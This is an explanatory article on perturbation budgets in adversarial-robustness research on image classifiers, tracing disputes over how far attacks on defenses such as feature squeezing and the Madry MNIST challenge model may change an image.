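# Disputes over perturbation budgets when defenses against adversarial images are broken

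## What a perturbation budget is and what a robustness claim says

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. With image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one of their demonstrations, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a series of barely changed photographs "ostrich". Researchers have since proposed many defenses, which are classifiers or training methods meant to keep the label correct despite such alterations, and other researchers have broken most of them.

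No classifier can keep the right label under every alteration, because an attacker free to change anything could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. A robustness claim therefore specifies how changes to an image are measured and the largest change permitted, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). The budget is part of the defense's threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to testing defenses, treats the threat model as part of the defense itself, because without one nobody could show a robustness claim to be false. It defines an altered image x′ as a valid adversarial example for an original x if the distance between the two is at most ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. The definition assumes that changes that small do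 not alter the picture's true class.

### Four ways to measure a change

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels and so 784 numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 numbers in all. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is then the list of differences between the altered image and the original, and a norm turns that list into a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

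$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the formula gives the sum of all the changes (L1), and with p = 2 it gives ordinary Euclidean length (L2). As p grows without limit, only the largest single change counts, which gives L∞. The L0 "norm", which does not quite fit the formula, is the number of pixels that differ by any amount.

The four measures can disagree sharply about which of two changes is the bigger. Take a CIFAR-10 image, and either shift every number in it by 8/255 or turn one black pixel white:

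| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 1,024 pixels | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 pixel | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The two perturbations are almost the same size in L2, but the second is about 32 times as large as the first in L∞ and 1/32 as large in L1. A budget is therefore meaningless without its norm, and budgets under different norms cannot be compared. For example, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) pairs an L∞ budget of 4/255 with an L2 budget of 0.314 on CIFAR-10, and an L∞ budget of 0.3 with an L2 budget of 1.5 on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner add that none of these norms perfectly measures what looks similar to a person.

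### Pixel units and the customary budgets

Most of the disputes concern L∞, where the budget caps how much each number in the image may change. Ordinary image files store each number in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004. A budget of 8/255 lets each number change by up to eight steps, or about 0.031. Papers sometimes omit the denominator. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure is on the 0 to 1 scale and the CIFAR-10 figure is in steps of 1/255, so the MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large.

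The idea of an L∞ budget goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reasoned that a sensible classifier has no reason to change its answer if every pixel change is too small for the image file format to record. One of their demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used ε = 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image in their network's number format. For MNIST they used a much larger budget, 0.25. They explained in a footnote that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, so a classifier should handle perturbations spanning half the pixel range, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. That argument does not apply to photographs, where intermediate shades hold much of the picture.

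Mądry and colleagues gave no such reason for 0.3 and 8. They wrote only that the permitted changes should capture perceptual similarity, and that earlier work had studied L∞ as a natural choice. Three years later, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, listed the customary L∞ budgets as 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, "no reasons for these choices are given". *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster ways of training robust networks, still uses 8/255 for most of its datasets because previous work did. The only exception is a set of greyscale tissue images, for which it uses 3/255 to avoid changing the true label.

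Risse and colleagues offered their own yardstick, the L∞ distance between the two most similar images with different labels in each dataset. This distance was 0.88 on MNIST and 0.27 on CIFAR-10. The customary budget of 0.3 on MNIST is about a third of that distance, and the customary 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is about a ninth. The test is lenient, though, because a picture can stop looking like a frog long before it matches a photograph of a ship in the dataset.

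Tests on people suggest that perturbations within a budget of 8/255 can change what some images appear to show. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 74% accuracy at that budget against AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. When they showed people the images AutoAttack produced, they estimated human accuracy at only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. The human study was small, so this figure is rough, but a perfect score at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 may be out of reach for any classifier that classifies images as people do.

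### Robust accuracy

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy at ε is the share that it still labels correctly when an attacker may use the whole budget on each image. The usual formal starting point is the worst-case loss, which Mądry and colleagues made the centre of their method:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

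In the formula, f is the classifier, x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The maximum is the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause for a given image, and the expectation averages these losses over images. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the robust error, the share of images for which at least one permitted change causes a mistake. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust error.

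An equivalent definition of robust accuracy makes the role of ε clearer. It uses an image's smallest fooling distance, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel the image, or 0 if the classifier already mislabels it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define robust accuracy at ε as the share of images whose smallest fooling distance is greater than ε.

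For most networks, nobody can compute these distances exactly. If an attack finds a fooling image at distance 5/255, the true distance is at most 5/255, but a better attack might find one at 3/255. Attacks that stay within the budget can therefore overestimate robust accuracy but never underestimate it. Carlini and Wagner contrast attacks with mathematical proofs that no fooling image exists within some distance, which are much harder to carry out. A published robust accuracy of 60% normally means that the network still classified 60% of the images correctly under the best attack anyone tried.

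### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

Attack algorithms come in two forms, both described in *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks that use the classifier's gradients. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and pushes the classifier as far towards a wrong answer as it can within that limit. The best-known is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used to train and test their networks. At each step, PGD calculates which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, makes a small change in that direction, and then pulls back any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. For each image, the result is whether the attack fooled the classifier at that one budget.

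A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to an image that produces a wrong answer, so its result for each image is a distance. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in this form in 2013, using the L2 norm. The search is harder than one within a fixed budget, but a single run yields an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. Plotting those estimates against the budget ε gives a robustness curve.

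The success rate of a minimum-norm attack is uninformative because the attack has no cap on distortion. Carlini and colleagues point out that any attack with unlimited distortion should succeed on 100% of images, since it can turn each one into an image of another class. They advise reporting the distortion instead, for instance its mean or median. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues drove six different models to 0% accuracy, so by success rate all six were equally weak. But the average distortion needed (a root-mean-square change per pixel) ranged from 0.058 for one small neural network to more than twice that, 0.14, for a heavily regularised linear classifier.

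### A worked example

Suppose a test set has ten images, and that their smallest fooling distances in L∞, in steps of 1/255, are these:

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fooling distance (× 1/255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 20 |

The classifier mislabels image A without any attack, so clean accuracy is 90%. At a budget of 4/255, the attacker can also fool it on B, C and D. The other six images have distances above 4/255, so robust accuracy is 60%. At 8/255, the attacker also succeeds on E, F and G, and robust accuracy falls to 30%, with only H, I and J still classified correctly. An unbounded attack succeeds on all ten images, so robust accuracy is 0% and the informative figure is the median distance, 5.5/255.

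If an imperfect attack misses the fooling image for G at 7/255 and finds none closer than 10/255, measured accuracy at 8/255 rises ten points to 40%, although the classifier has not changed.

Robust accuracy can never rise as the budget ε grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. An image that can be changed enough to be misclassified at 4/255 can also be misclassified at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues use this to check evaluations, since an attack that succeeds less often with a larger budget is probably faulty.

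### The grey-image argument

No classifier can have robust accuracy above 10% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so none is more than 0.5 from the middle, and an attacker who knows nothing about the network can change every value in every image to 0.5. The whole test set then becomes copies of one flat grey picture, and the classifier has to give that picture some label. If the label is "frog", it is correct only for the images that began as frogs. The test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, so the classifier scores at most 10%, the same as random guessing.

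Mądry and colleagues used this check in 2017 against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Carlini and colleagues later made it one of their routine checks, advising that accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when the distortion is high. They offer a similar ceiling for L2 on MNIST, where the median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is under 9, so a claim of robustness beyond that distance is not credible.

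Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable at budgets well below 0.5. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 images with different labels that Risse and colleagues found is 0.27 apart in L∞ distance, so the midpoint is 0.135 from each image. Any label a classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for at least one of the two. A single pair barely lowers accuracy, but the classes become harder to keep apart as ε grows. According to Carlini and colleagues, noise of 0.2 also makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable to people, while MNIST digits often remain readable at 0.3.

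### "The attack used too much" and "the defense was tested with too little"

Two complaints about ε recur when researchers argue over a broken defense. In the first, defenders object that the attacker exceeded the budget they had claimed to resist. In the worked example, an attacker who uses 12/255 against a defense claimed to hold at 8/255 will report 10% accuracy, when the accuracy at 8/255 is 30%. Carlini and colleagues agree with the defenders in principle. If a paper claims robustness up to an L2 norm of 1.5, an attack has to stay below 1.5 to count as a break. They write that finding larger perturbations that fool the defense can still be useful research, because these may show that the defense has little practical value.

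In one recent case, the defender was right that an attack had exceeded the budget, but corrected attacks still removed most of the claimed robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several resolutions of the image. Its first version reported near-zero accuracy under attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), by one of the defense's two inventors, traced that result to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues accepted the correction and ran new attacks within the limit.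 On 100 test images per dataset, accuracy fell from the 62% that AutoAttack had left to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. In Fort's own preliminary tests on a larger model, accuracy under attack was just over 20% on CIFAR-100.

Critics make the second complaint, that the defenders chose a budget so small that surviving it proves little. If the defenders had tested the imaginary defense at 2/255, they could have truthfully reported 70%. The results of Risse and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show how robust a weak network can look at a small budget. A small network with ordinary training and no defense kept 40% accuracy at 1/255 and 1% at 4/255. The same design after adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, kept 62% at 1/255, 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255. Quoting only the 62% would be accurate, but it would leave out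 that the network fails on about nine images in ten at 8/255, the budget most papers use. Under the rule of Carlini and colleagues, a critic who attacks the network at 8/255 has not broken the claim, because the claim covered only perturbations up to 1/255.

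## Feature squeezing: a break answered by capping the perturbation

Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi of the University of Virginia used a method called feature squeezing to build a detector for adversarial examples. A group at Berkeley got past an early version of it on every image they tried. In 2017, the Virginia group replied that the attack changed the images too much, and that its success nearly vanished once they capped each pixel's change at 0.3. The reply has some merit for MNIST, although the capped test was weak, but it did not address CIFAR-10.

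### How the detector works

Feature squeezing leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a check on each incoming image. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observed that images carry far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the surplus. Their detector runs the classifier on the original image and on simplified copies of it, then compares the outputs. Simplification should barely change the output for an ordinary image, but it tends to destroy an adversarial perturbation, which changes the output a lot.

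The paper calls its simplifications squeezers. One reduces the number of shades. To leave i bits per value, it multiplies each pixel value by 2^i − 1, rounds to a whole number, then divides by 2^i − 1. With one bit, everything below 0.5 becomes 0 and everything above becomes 1, so an MNIST digit turns black and white. Another squeezer, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated specks. For colour images, the detector adds a third squeezer, which averages each patch with similar patches elsewhere in the image. Reducing the shades works best against small changes to many pixels, while the median filter works best against large changes to a few.

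A classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The detector's score is the L1 distance between the list for the original image and the list for the squeezed copy:

$$\text{score} = \|g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}})\|_1$$

The score runs from 0, when the two lists are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different class for each version of the image. Suppose an attacker has altered a handwritten 1 so that the classifier gives it a 98% chance of being a 4 and a 2% chance of being a 1. If the black-and-white copy gets 1% for 4 and 99% for 1, the score is 0.97 + 0.97 = 1.94, and the detector rejects the image. With several squeezers, the detector uses the largest score.

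Xu and colleagues set the rejection threshold so that at most 5% of the legitimate images in their training half exceeded it. The threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST and 1.1402 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the detector rejects an image if squeezing moves more than about 0.15% of the probability from one class to another. Squeezing disturbs ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs much more, so the detector has to allow a shift of 57%. An image that the classifier labels "ship" with certainty can pass even if the classifier assigns the squeezed copy a higher probability of being a frog than a ship.

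### The claimed detection rates

Xu and colleagues tested the detector with eleven attacks, each run on 100 images per dataset. It caught 98.15% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and 85.94% on ImageNet, while wrongly rejecting about 4%, 5% and 8% of ordinary images. When they lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10, to match a rival detector, the detection rate fell to 78.75% and 61.88%.

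Two of the attacks worked within a fixed L∞ budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps and, like PGD, keeps the total within ε. On MNIST both ran at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, FGSM ran at 0.016, about 4/255, and BIM at 0.008, about 2/255. Most of the other attacks tried to keep the change small in L2 or L0, and had no L∞ limit at all. The sizes of the resulting changes on MNIST differed widely:

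| Attack on MNIST | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.91 | 0.302 | 100% |
| BIM | 4.76 | 0.302 | 97.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ version | 4.09 | 0.251 | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 version | 2.87 | 0.656 | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 version | 4.54 | 0.996 | 91.1% |
| JSMA, an L0 attack | 4.33 | 1.000 | 100% |

The last four rows are for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label, here the digit after the true one. FGSM and BIM are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success.

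None of these attacks took the detector into account. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, a short note on an earlier version, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) left attackers who adapt to the defense for further research, writing that such adaptation "appears to be non-trivial".

### The adaptive attack

An attacker who knows about the detector needs an image that the classifier mislabels and whose squeezed copies get nearly the same wrong answer. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, built their search for such images on the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, which looks for an altered image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

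$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot J(F(x'), y)$$

The first term is the squared size of the change. J is a penalty that falls as the classifier F moves away from the correct label y, and c sets how much the penalty counts. To handle the detector, He and colleagues ran two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on its median-filtered copy, and pushed both towards a wrong answer. They could not do the same for the reduction in shades, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the calculation doesn't show which way to adjust the pixel. Instead, they searched without that squeezer, checked during the search whether the rounded copies also fooled the classifier, and restarted from random points to get more chances. They kept only images that scored below 0.3076, the threshold of the early MNIST detector they were attacking.

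The attack succeeded on every image in both datasets. These are the average L2 distortions it needed against each part of the defense and against the combined detector:

| Obstacle | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 median filter alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Fewer shades alone (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

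He and colleagues described the 4.76 on MNIST as "still very small". On CIFAR-10, the combined detector was easier to evade than one of its parts. The adversarial images had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for unaltered photographs, so a stricter threshold would also have rejected many ordinary images.

The paper gives no L∞ figures for these images, and they cannot be calculated from the L2 distances. An L2 distance of 4.76 on MNIST could mean that all 784 pixels changed by 0.17, well inside the usual L∞ budget of 0.3, or that about 23 pixels changed from black to white.

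### The reply

The two groups were on good terms. Xu and colleagues had shared their code and the details of their method, He and colleagues thanked Xu and Evans for discussing the work, and the Berkeley group passed on its attack code in return. With that code, Xu and colleagues reran the attack on their own MNIST classifier and their final detector, whose threshold of 0.0029 was about a hundredth of the old one. They put the results in the published version of *Feature Squeezing*:

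| Attacker's goal | Success, no cap | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ | Success, capped at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong digit | 68% | 2.80 | 0.79 | 1% |
| The next digit | 44% | 4.14 | 0.89 | 0% |
| The least likely digit | 24% | 4.67 | 0.88 | 0% |

They attributed the fall from 100% to 68% to the smaller threshold and the different classifier. But they also argued that even 68% was a poor measure of robustness, because an attack with no cap can always succeed eventually, often with an image that is unrecognizable or plainly suspicious. The L∞ averages show that the changes were large, since a typical successful image had at least one pixel that moved by more than three quarters of the whole range.

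Xu, Evans and Qi clipped the perturbations at a series of budgets from 0 to 1 and plotted the attacker's success against the budget, which they considered a more realistic measure. At 0.3, the limit in many papers and the budget at which Mądry and colleagues had trained their MNIST model, the attack almost never succeeded. When they presented *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2018) at a security conference, they labeled two points on the same plot "Common ε" and "Unbounded". On a poster, they summarized the result as "Low success rates if we limit the perturbation magnitude."

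The plot was a good answer because it let readers choose their own budget and showed how much of the attack's success depended on large changes. But the curve's reliability depends on the quality of the attack used for each point.

### Clipping and searching within the cap

The attack minimized the L2 size of the perturbation without limiting L∞, and the authors then clipped its perturbations to 0.3 per pixel. Clipping afterward is a much weaker test than letting the attacker search within 0.3. Suppose a classifier gives a wrong answer once a weighted sum of the pixel changes reaches 4.8. One pixel has a weight of 4 and sixteen others have a weight of 1. The smallest change in L2 that works is 0.6 on the heavy pixel and 0.15 on each of the others, because 4 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.15 = 4.8. Clipping this at 0.3 halves the heavy pixel's contribution, so the sum drops to 3.6 and the attack fails. An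 attacker who knew about the cap would change the light pixels more. Changing all seventeen pixels by 0.24 is enough to fool the classifier, yet the clipped test would make the classifier look safe at 0.3.

The figures of 1%, 0% and 0% are therefore lower limits on what an attacker can do at 0.3. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on a later detector, gives an example of the stronger test. Its adaptive attack searches only among changes of at most 8/255 and tries to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's score. It takes 50 steps from a random start, with five repeated runs and three weightings of the two aims.

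Even without a cap, the rerun attack was probably not close to the best possible. Xu and colleagues also tried a randomized detector, in which the cutoff between black and white varied around 0.5, and the three success rates fell to about 17%, 16% and 8%. When they made the attack fool cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once, the rates rose to about 47%, 35% and 29%. The last rate is higher than the 24% that the rerun attack achieved against the fixed detector, even though randomness should make an attacker's job harder.

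There is still good reason to expect the MNIST detector to hold up better at 0.3 than at larger budgets. As Xu and colleagues point out, a change of 0.3 cannot push a pixel across the 0.5 cutoff if it started below 0.2 or above 0.8, as most MNIST pixels do. To pass the detector, an attacker has to make the classifier mislabel the black-and-white copy too. At 0.3, the only pixels that can flip in that copy are the intermediate greys, which lie mostly along the edges of the pen strokes. With a budget just above 0.5, every pixel can flip. Xu and colleagues describe an image made entirely of the values 0.49 and 0.51. It looks flat grey to a person, but the squeezer rounds it to whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. They expected the full detector to catch that trick, but it shows how much control a larger budget gives an attacker.

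So the true success rate at 0.3 on MNIST is at least 1% and may well be far below 68%. Neither group ran the attack that would have narrowed this range.

### An L2 attack under an L∞ cap

The cap of 0.3 was also introduced only after the attack. *Feature Squeezing* defines an adversarial example as a misclassified image within some distance ε of the original, but it allows several norms and sets no value of ε for any of them, so He and colleagues had no stated budget to exceed.

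The paper's own tests did not follow the 0.3 rule either. The 98.15% detection rate on MNIST was measured on ten attacks, six of which produced changes with an average L∞ of 0.656 or more. It is hard to see why changes above 0.3 should count when the detector catches them but not when they get past it.

A defender could reasonably answer that each norm needs its own budget, and that L0 attacks naturally make large changes to a few pixels. By that reasoning, the adaptive attack should be judged in L2, the norm it was designed to minimize. Its untargeted version had an average L2 perturbation of 2.80, close to the 2.87 of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on the same classifier and the same 100 images. FGSM, which stayed within the L∞ cap of 0.3, averaged 5.91 in L2 on those images. The adaptive attack's changes were therefore less than half as large as FGSM's in L2, although they were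 larger in L∞.

### What the reply left out on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues reran the attack only on MNIST. They explained that their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors relied on the patch-averaging squeezer, and they had no version of it in TensorFlow, the software the attack used.

Neither of their arguments carries over easily to CIFAR-10. The final detector's threshold there was 1.1402, nearly four times as lenient as the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had respected. The perturbations were also much smaller. An L2 change of 0.601, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, comes to less than 3/255 per value. The actual changes were surely less even, so some values must have moved further, but the total L2 change lies between those of the paper's own BIM (0.368) and FGSM (0.863) attacks. The final detector did have the extra squeezer, which the Berkeley attack was never tested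 against, so the attack's result on CIFAR-10 does not automatically transfer to that detector.

Even non-adaptive attacks got past the CIFAR-10 detector at small budgets. In Xu and colleagues' own results, it caught only 20.8% of the successful FGSM images at 0.016 (about 4/255) and 55% of the successful BIM images at 0.008 (about 2/255). FGSM had fooled the classifier on 85% of the images and BIM on 92%, so an attacker with no knowledge of the detector got a wrong label past it on about 67% of the images with FGSM and 41% with BIM. The rates are rough because each rests on a few dozen examples, but both budgets are well below the customary 8/255. On ImageNet, BIM got a wrong label past the detector on about 36% of the images, with an average L∞ change of 0.004 (about 1/255).

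The headline rate of 84.53% doesn't show the low detection rates for FGSM and BIM because it averages over eleven attacks. Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if any one attack succeeds on it, even if the other ten fail. Xu and colleagues reported the low rates and called them surprising. They suspected that FGSM and BIM made larger changes than the newer attacks, while their squeezers suited small ones. That explanation fits FGSM but not BIM, whose average L∞ of 0.008 on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the 0.012 and 0.014 of the two Carlini–Wagner L∞ attacks, which the detector caught 98% and 100% of the time.

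The attacker's goal fits the pattern better. Eight of the eleven attacks were targeted. The three untargeted ones, FGSM, BIM and an L2 attack called DeepFool, had the three lowest detection rates on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attacker who will accept any wrong label has an easier task, and untargeted attacks made up less than a third of the average.

### Raising the strength on purpose

A few months later, Sharma and Chen (2018) took the opposite approach to the perturbation budget in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. They used attacks not designed to evade the detector and increased their strength until the adversarial images got past it. They tested the same pre-trained classifiers with the same thresholds.

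For the iterative attack, which they call I-FGSM and which works like BIM, turning it up meant raising ε from the original values of 0.3 and 0.008. For the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack it meant raising a confidence setting, κ, which fixes how far the wrong class's raw score must exceed that of every other class. The original tests had used κ = 10. A more confident mistake takes a larger change, but it is also more likely to survive squeezing. They also used a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack, EAD, which penalizes the L1 size of the change as well as the L2 size and so concentrates it in fewer pixels. These are some of their results for untargeted attacks:

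| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | I-FGSM | 100% | 10.17 | 0.900 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, κ = 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.831 |
| MNIST | EAD, κ = 20 | 80% | 2.77 | 0.921 |
| MNIST | EAD, κ = 40 | 97% | 3.80 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | I-FGSM | 100% | 1.83 | 0.070 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 |
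| CIFAR-10 | EAD, κ = 50 | 94% | 1.55 | 0.206 |

The iterative attack's 100% success rate on MNIST is very weak evidence against feature squeezing, because the attack's average L2 perturbation of 10.17 exceeds the limit of about 9 that Carlini and colleagues give for credible robustness on that dataset.

The EAD results on MNIST are harder to dismiss, although their L∞ changes are about as large as possible and would not count under a cap of 0.3. At κ = 20, EAD succeeded on 80% of images with an average L2 change of 2.77, compared with 68% at 2.80 for the adaptive attack. When the target was the least likely digit, EAD succeeded on 93% with an average L2 change of 4.77, compared with 24% at 4.67 for the adaptive attack. EAD was not designed to evade the detector, yet it outperformed the attack that was, which is another sign that the rerun in *Feature Squeezing* was far from the strongest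 available.

On CIFAR-10, the iterative attack needed an L∞ of 0.07, or about 18/255, for complete success. That is nearly nine times the budget Xu and colleagues used for BIM, and more than twice the 8/255 that became customary. The result does not refute robustness at 8/255 under the rule that an attack must keep to the stated budget. At κ = 10, the average L∞ was 0.033, which is closer to 8/255, and the untargeted attack succeeded on 32% of images while the targeted versions succeeded on none. This supports the idea that the original detection rates depended considerably on the choice of targeted attacks.

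### "Visually similar" or a number

Sharma and Chen considered their large budgets legitimate. They proposed that defenders should test against the strongest attack whose results remain "visually similar to the inputs", however large the perturbation is in any norm. This standard allows an L∞ perturbation of 0.07 on a photograph if the picture still looks much the same, and they judged that their images did. They also applied the standard to their own work, conceding that the iterative attack's MNIST images were clearly distorted at the budgets where it worked best.

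Xu and colleagues would have agreed about the purpose. They explain ε as a stand-in for how close an image must be to the original to fool a human observer, and they left DeepFool out of their MNIST tests because its images looked unrecognizable. But the numerical cap is a poor stand-in when only one pixel changes. Turning one dot in the corner of a digit from black to white is an L∞ change of 1, and no reader would mistake the digit because of it.

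But the visual standard depends on the viewer, and the two sides reached opposite conclusions about perturbations of similar size. He and colleagues called an average L2 change of 4.76 on MNIST very small, and He's 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples*, repeated the figure and the description. Xu and colleagues found many unrecognizable and suspicious images in a set from their strengthened attack, with average changes from 3.63 to 5.76. Sharma and Chen saw minimal distortion in EAD images with changes between 2.3 and 3.3. They all printed samples for readers to inspect, but none supported these judgments with a test on people.

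A numerical budget at least lets others check the claim, provided the defender states the budget before the attack and the attacker reports success at that budget. Sharma and Chen raised ε step by step and showed sample CIFAR-10 images at budgets including 0.008, 0.04 and 0.07. But they published the iterative attack's success rate only at the lowest budget where the rate reached its maximum. The rate at 0.04, close to 8/255, would have been more informative about the detector than the 100% at 0.07.

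## The MNIST challenge model and attacks beyond its limit of 0.3

Xu and colleagues capped the attack on feature squeezing at 0.3, the same limit that had been announced in advance for a better-known defense. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3 and invited anyone to attack it within that limit. The network held up well within the limit, but it failed on most images once attackers used somewhat larger changes or measured them in another norm. These failures did not contradict the claim at 0.3, but they raised the question of how useful that claim was.

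### Training on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training as the defense. For each batch of digits, they ran PGD against the current network, starting from a random point within 0.3 of each image and taking 40 steps of 0.01. They then adjusted the weights to lower the network's loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels. The goal was to find the weights that make the worst-case loss at ε = 0.3 as small as possible.

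The method works only if lowering the loss on the images PGD finds also lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

An undefended network of the same design scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM, the single-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 95.6% under FGSM. It scored 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts, the strongest attack in the paper.

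### The challenge

The group then published the training code and the network's design but kept the weights secret. The rules of *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) required contestants to submit altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, with no pixel more than 0.3 from its original value. A script checked the images against this limit and measured the secret network's accuracy on them. Contestants had to craft their images on other networks and hope that they transferred, meaning that they also fooled the secret one. The best entry reduced the secret network's accuracy to 92.76%.

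The organizers stopped taking these entries on 15 October 2017 and released the weights four days later. They then opened a second leaderboard for attacks that used them. The first attack listed, PGD, reduced the model's accuracy to 89.62%. Researchers added twelve more, and the last, in August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. A fall of only 1.62 points in almost four years is strong evidence that the original estimate at 0.3 was nearly right.

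### The elastic-net attack

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, objected to the rule itself. They argued that an L∞ limit handicaps attacks designed for other norms and places an unrealistic constraint on the attacker. So they dropped the limit and tested the elastic-net attack (EAD), the same method they later used against feature squeezing. For an original image x₀ and a target label t, EAD looks for the image x that minimizes:

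$$c\cdot f(x,t) + \beta\,\|x-x_0\|_1 + \|x-x_0\|_2^2$$

The penalty f falls until the attack reaches the confidence margin κ. The weight of this penalty is c, and the weight of the L1 term is β. When β is 0, the attack reduces to the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. The best value of β was 0.01, the largest tested.

They ran the attack on three undefended networks at once, using 1,000 test digits, and then showed the results to the challenge model. A larger κ makes images more likely to transfer. These are the results when any wrong label counted as a success:

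| Attack | Success | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.60 | 0.94 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
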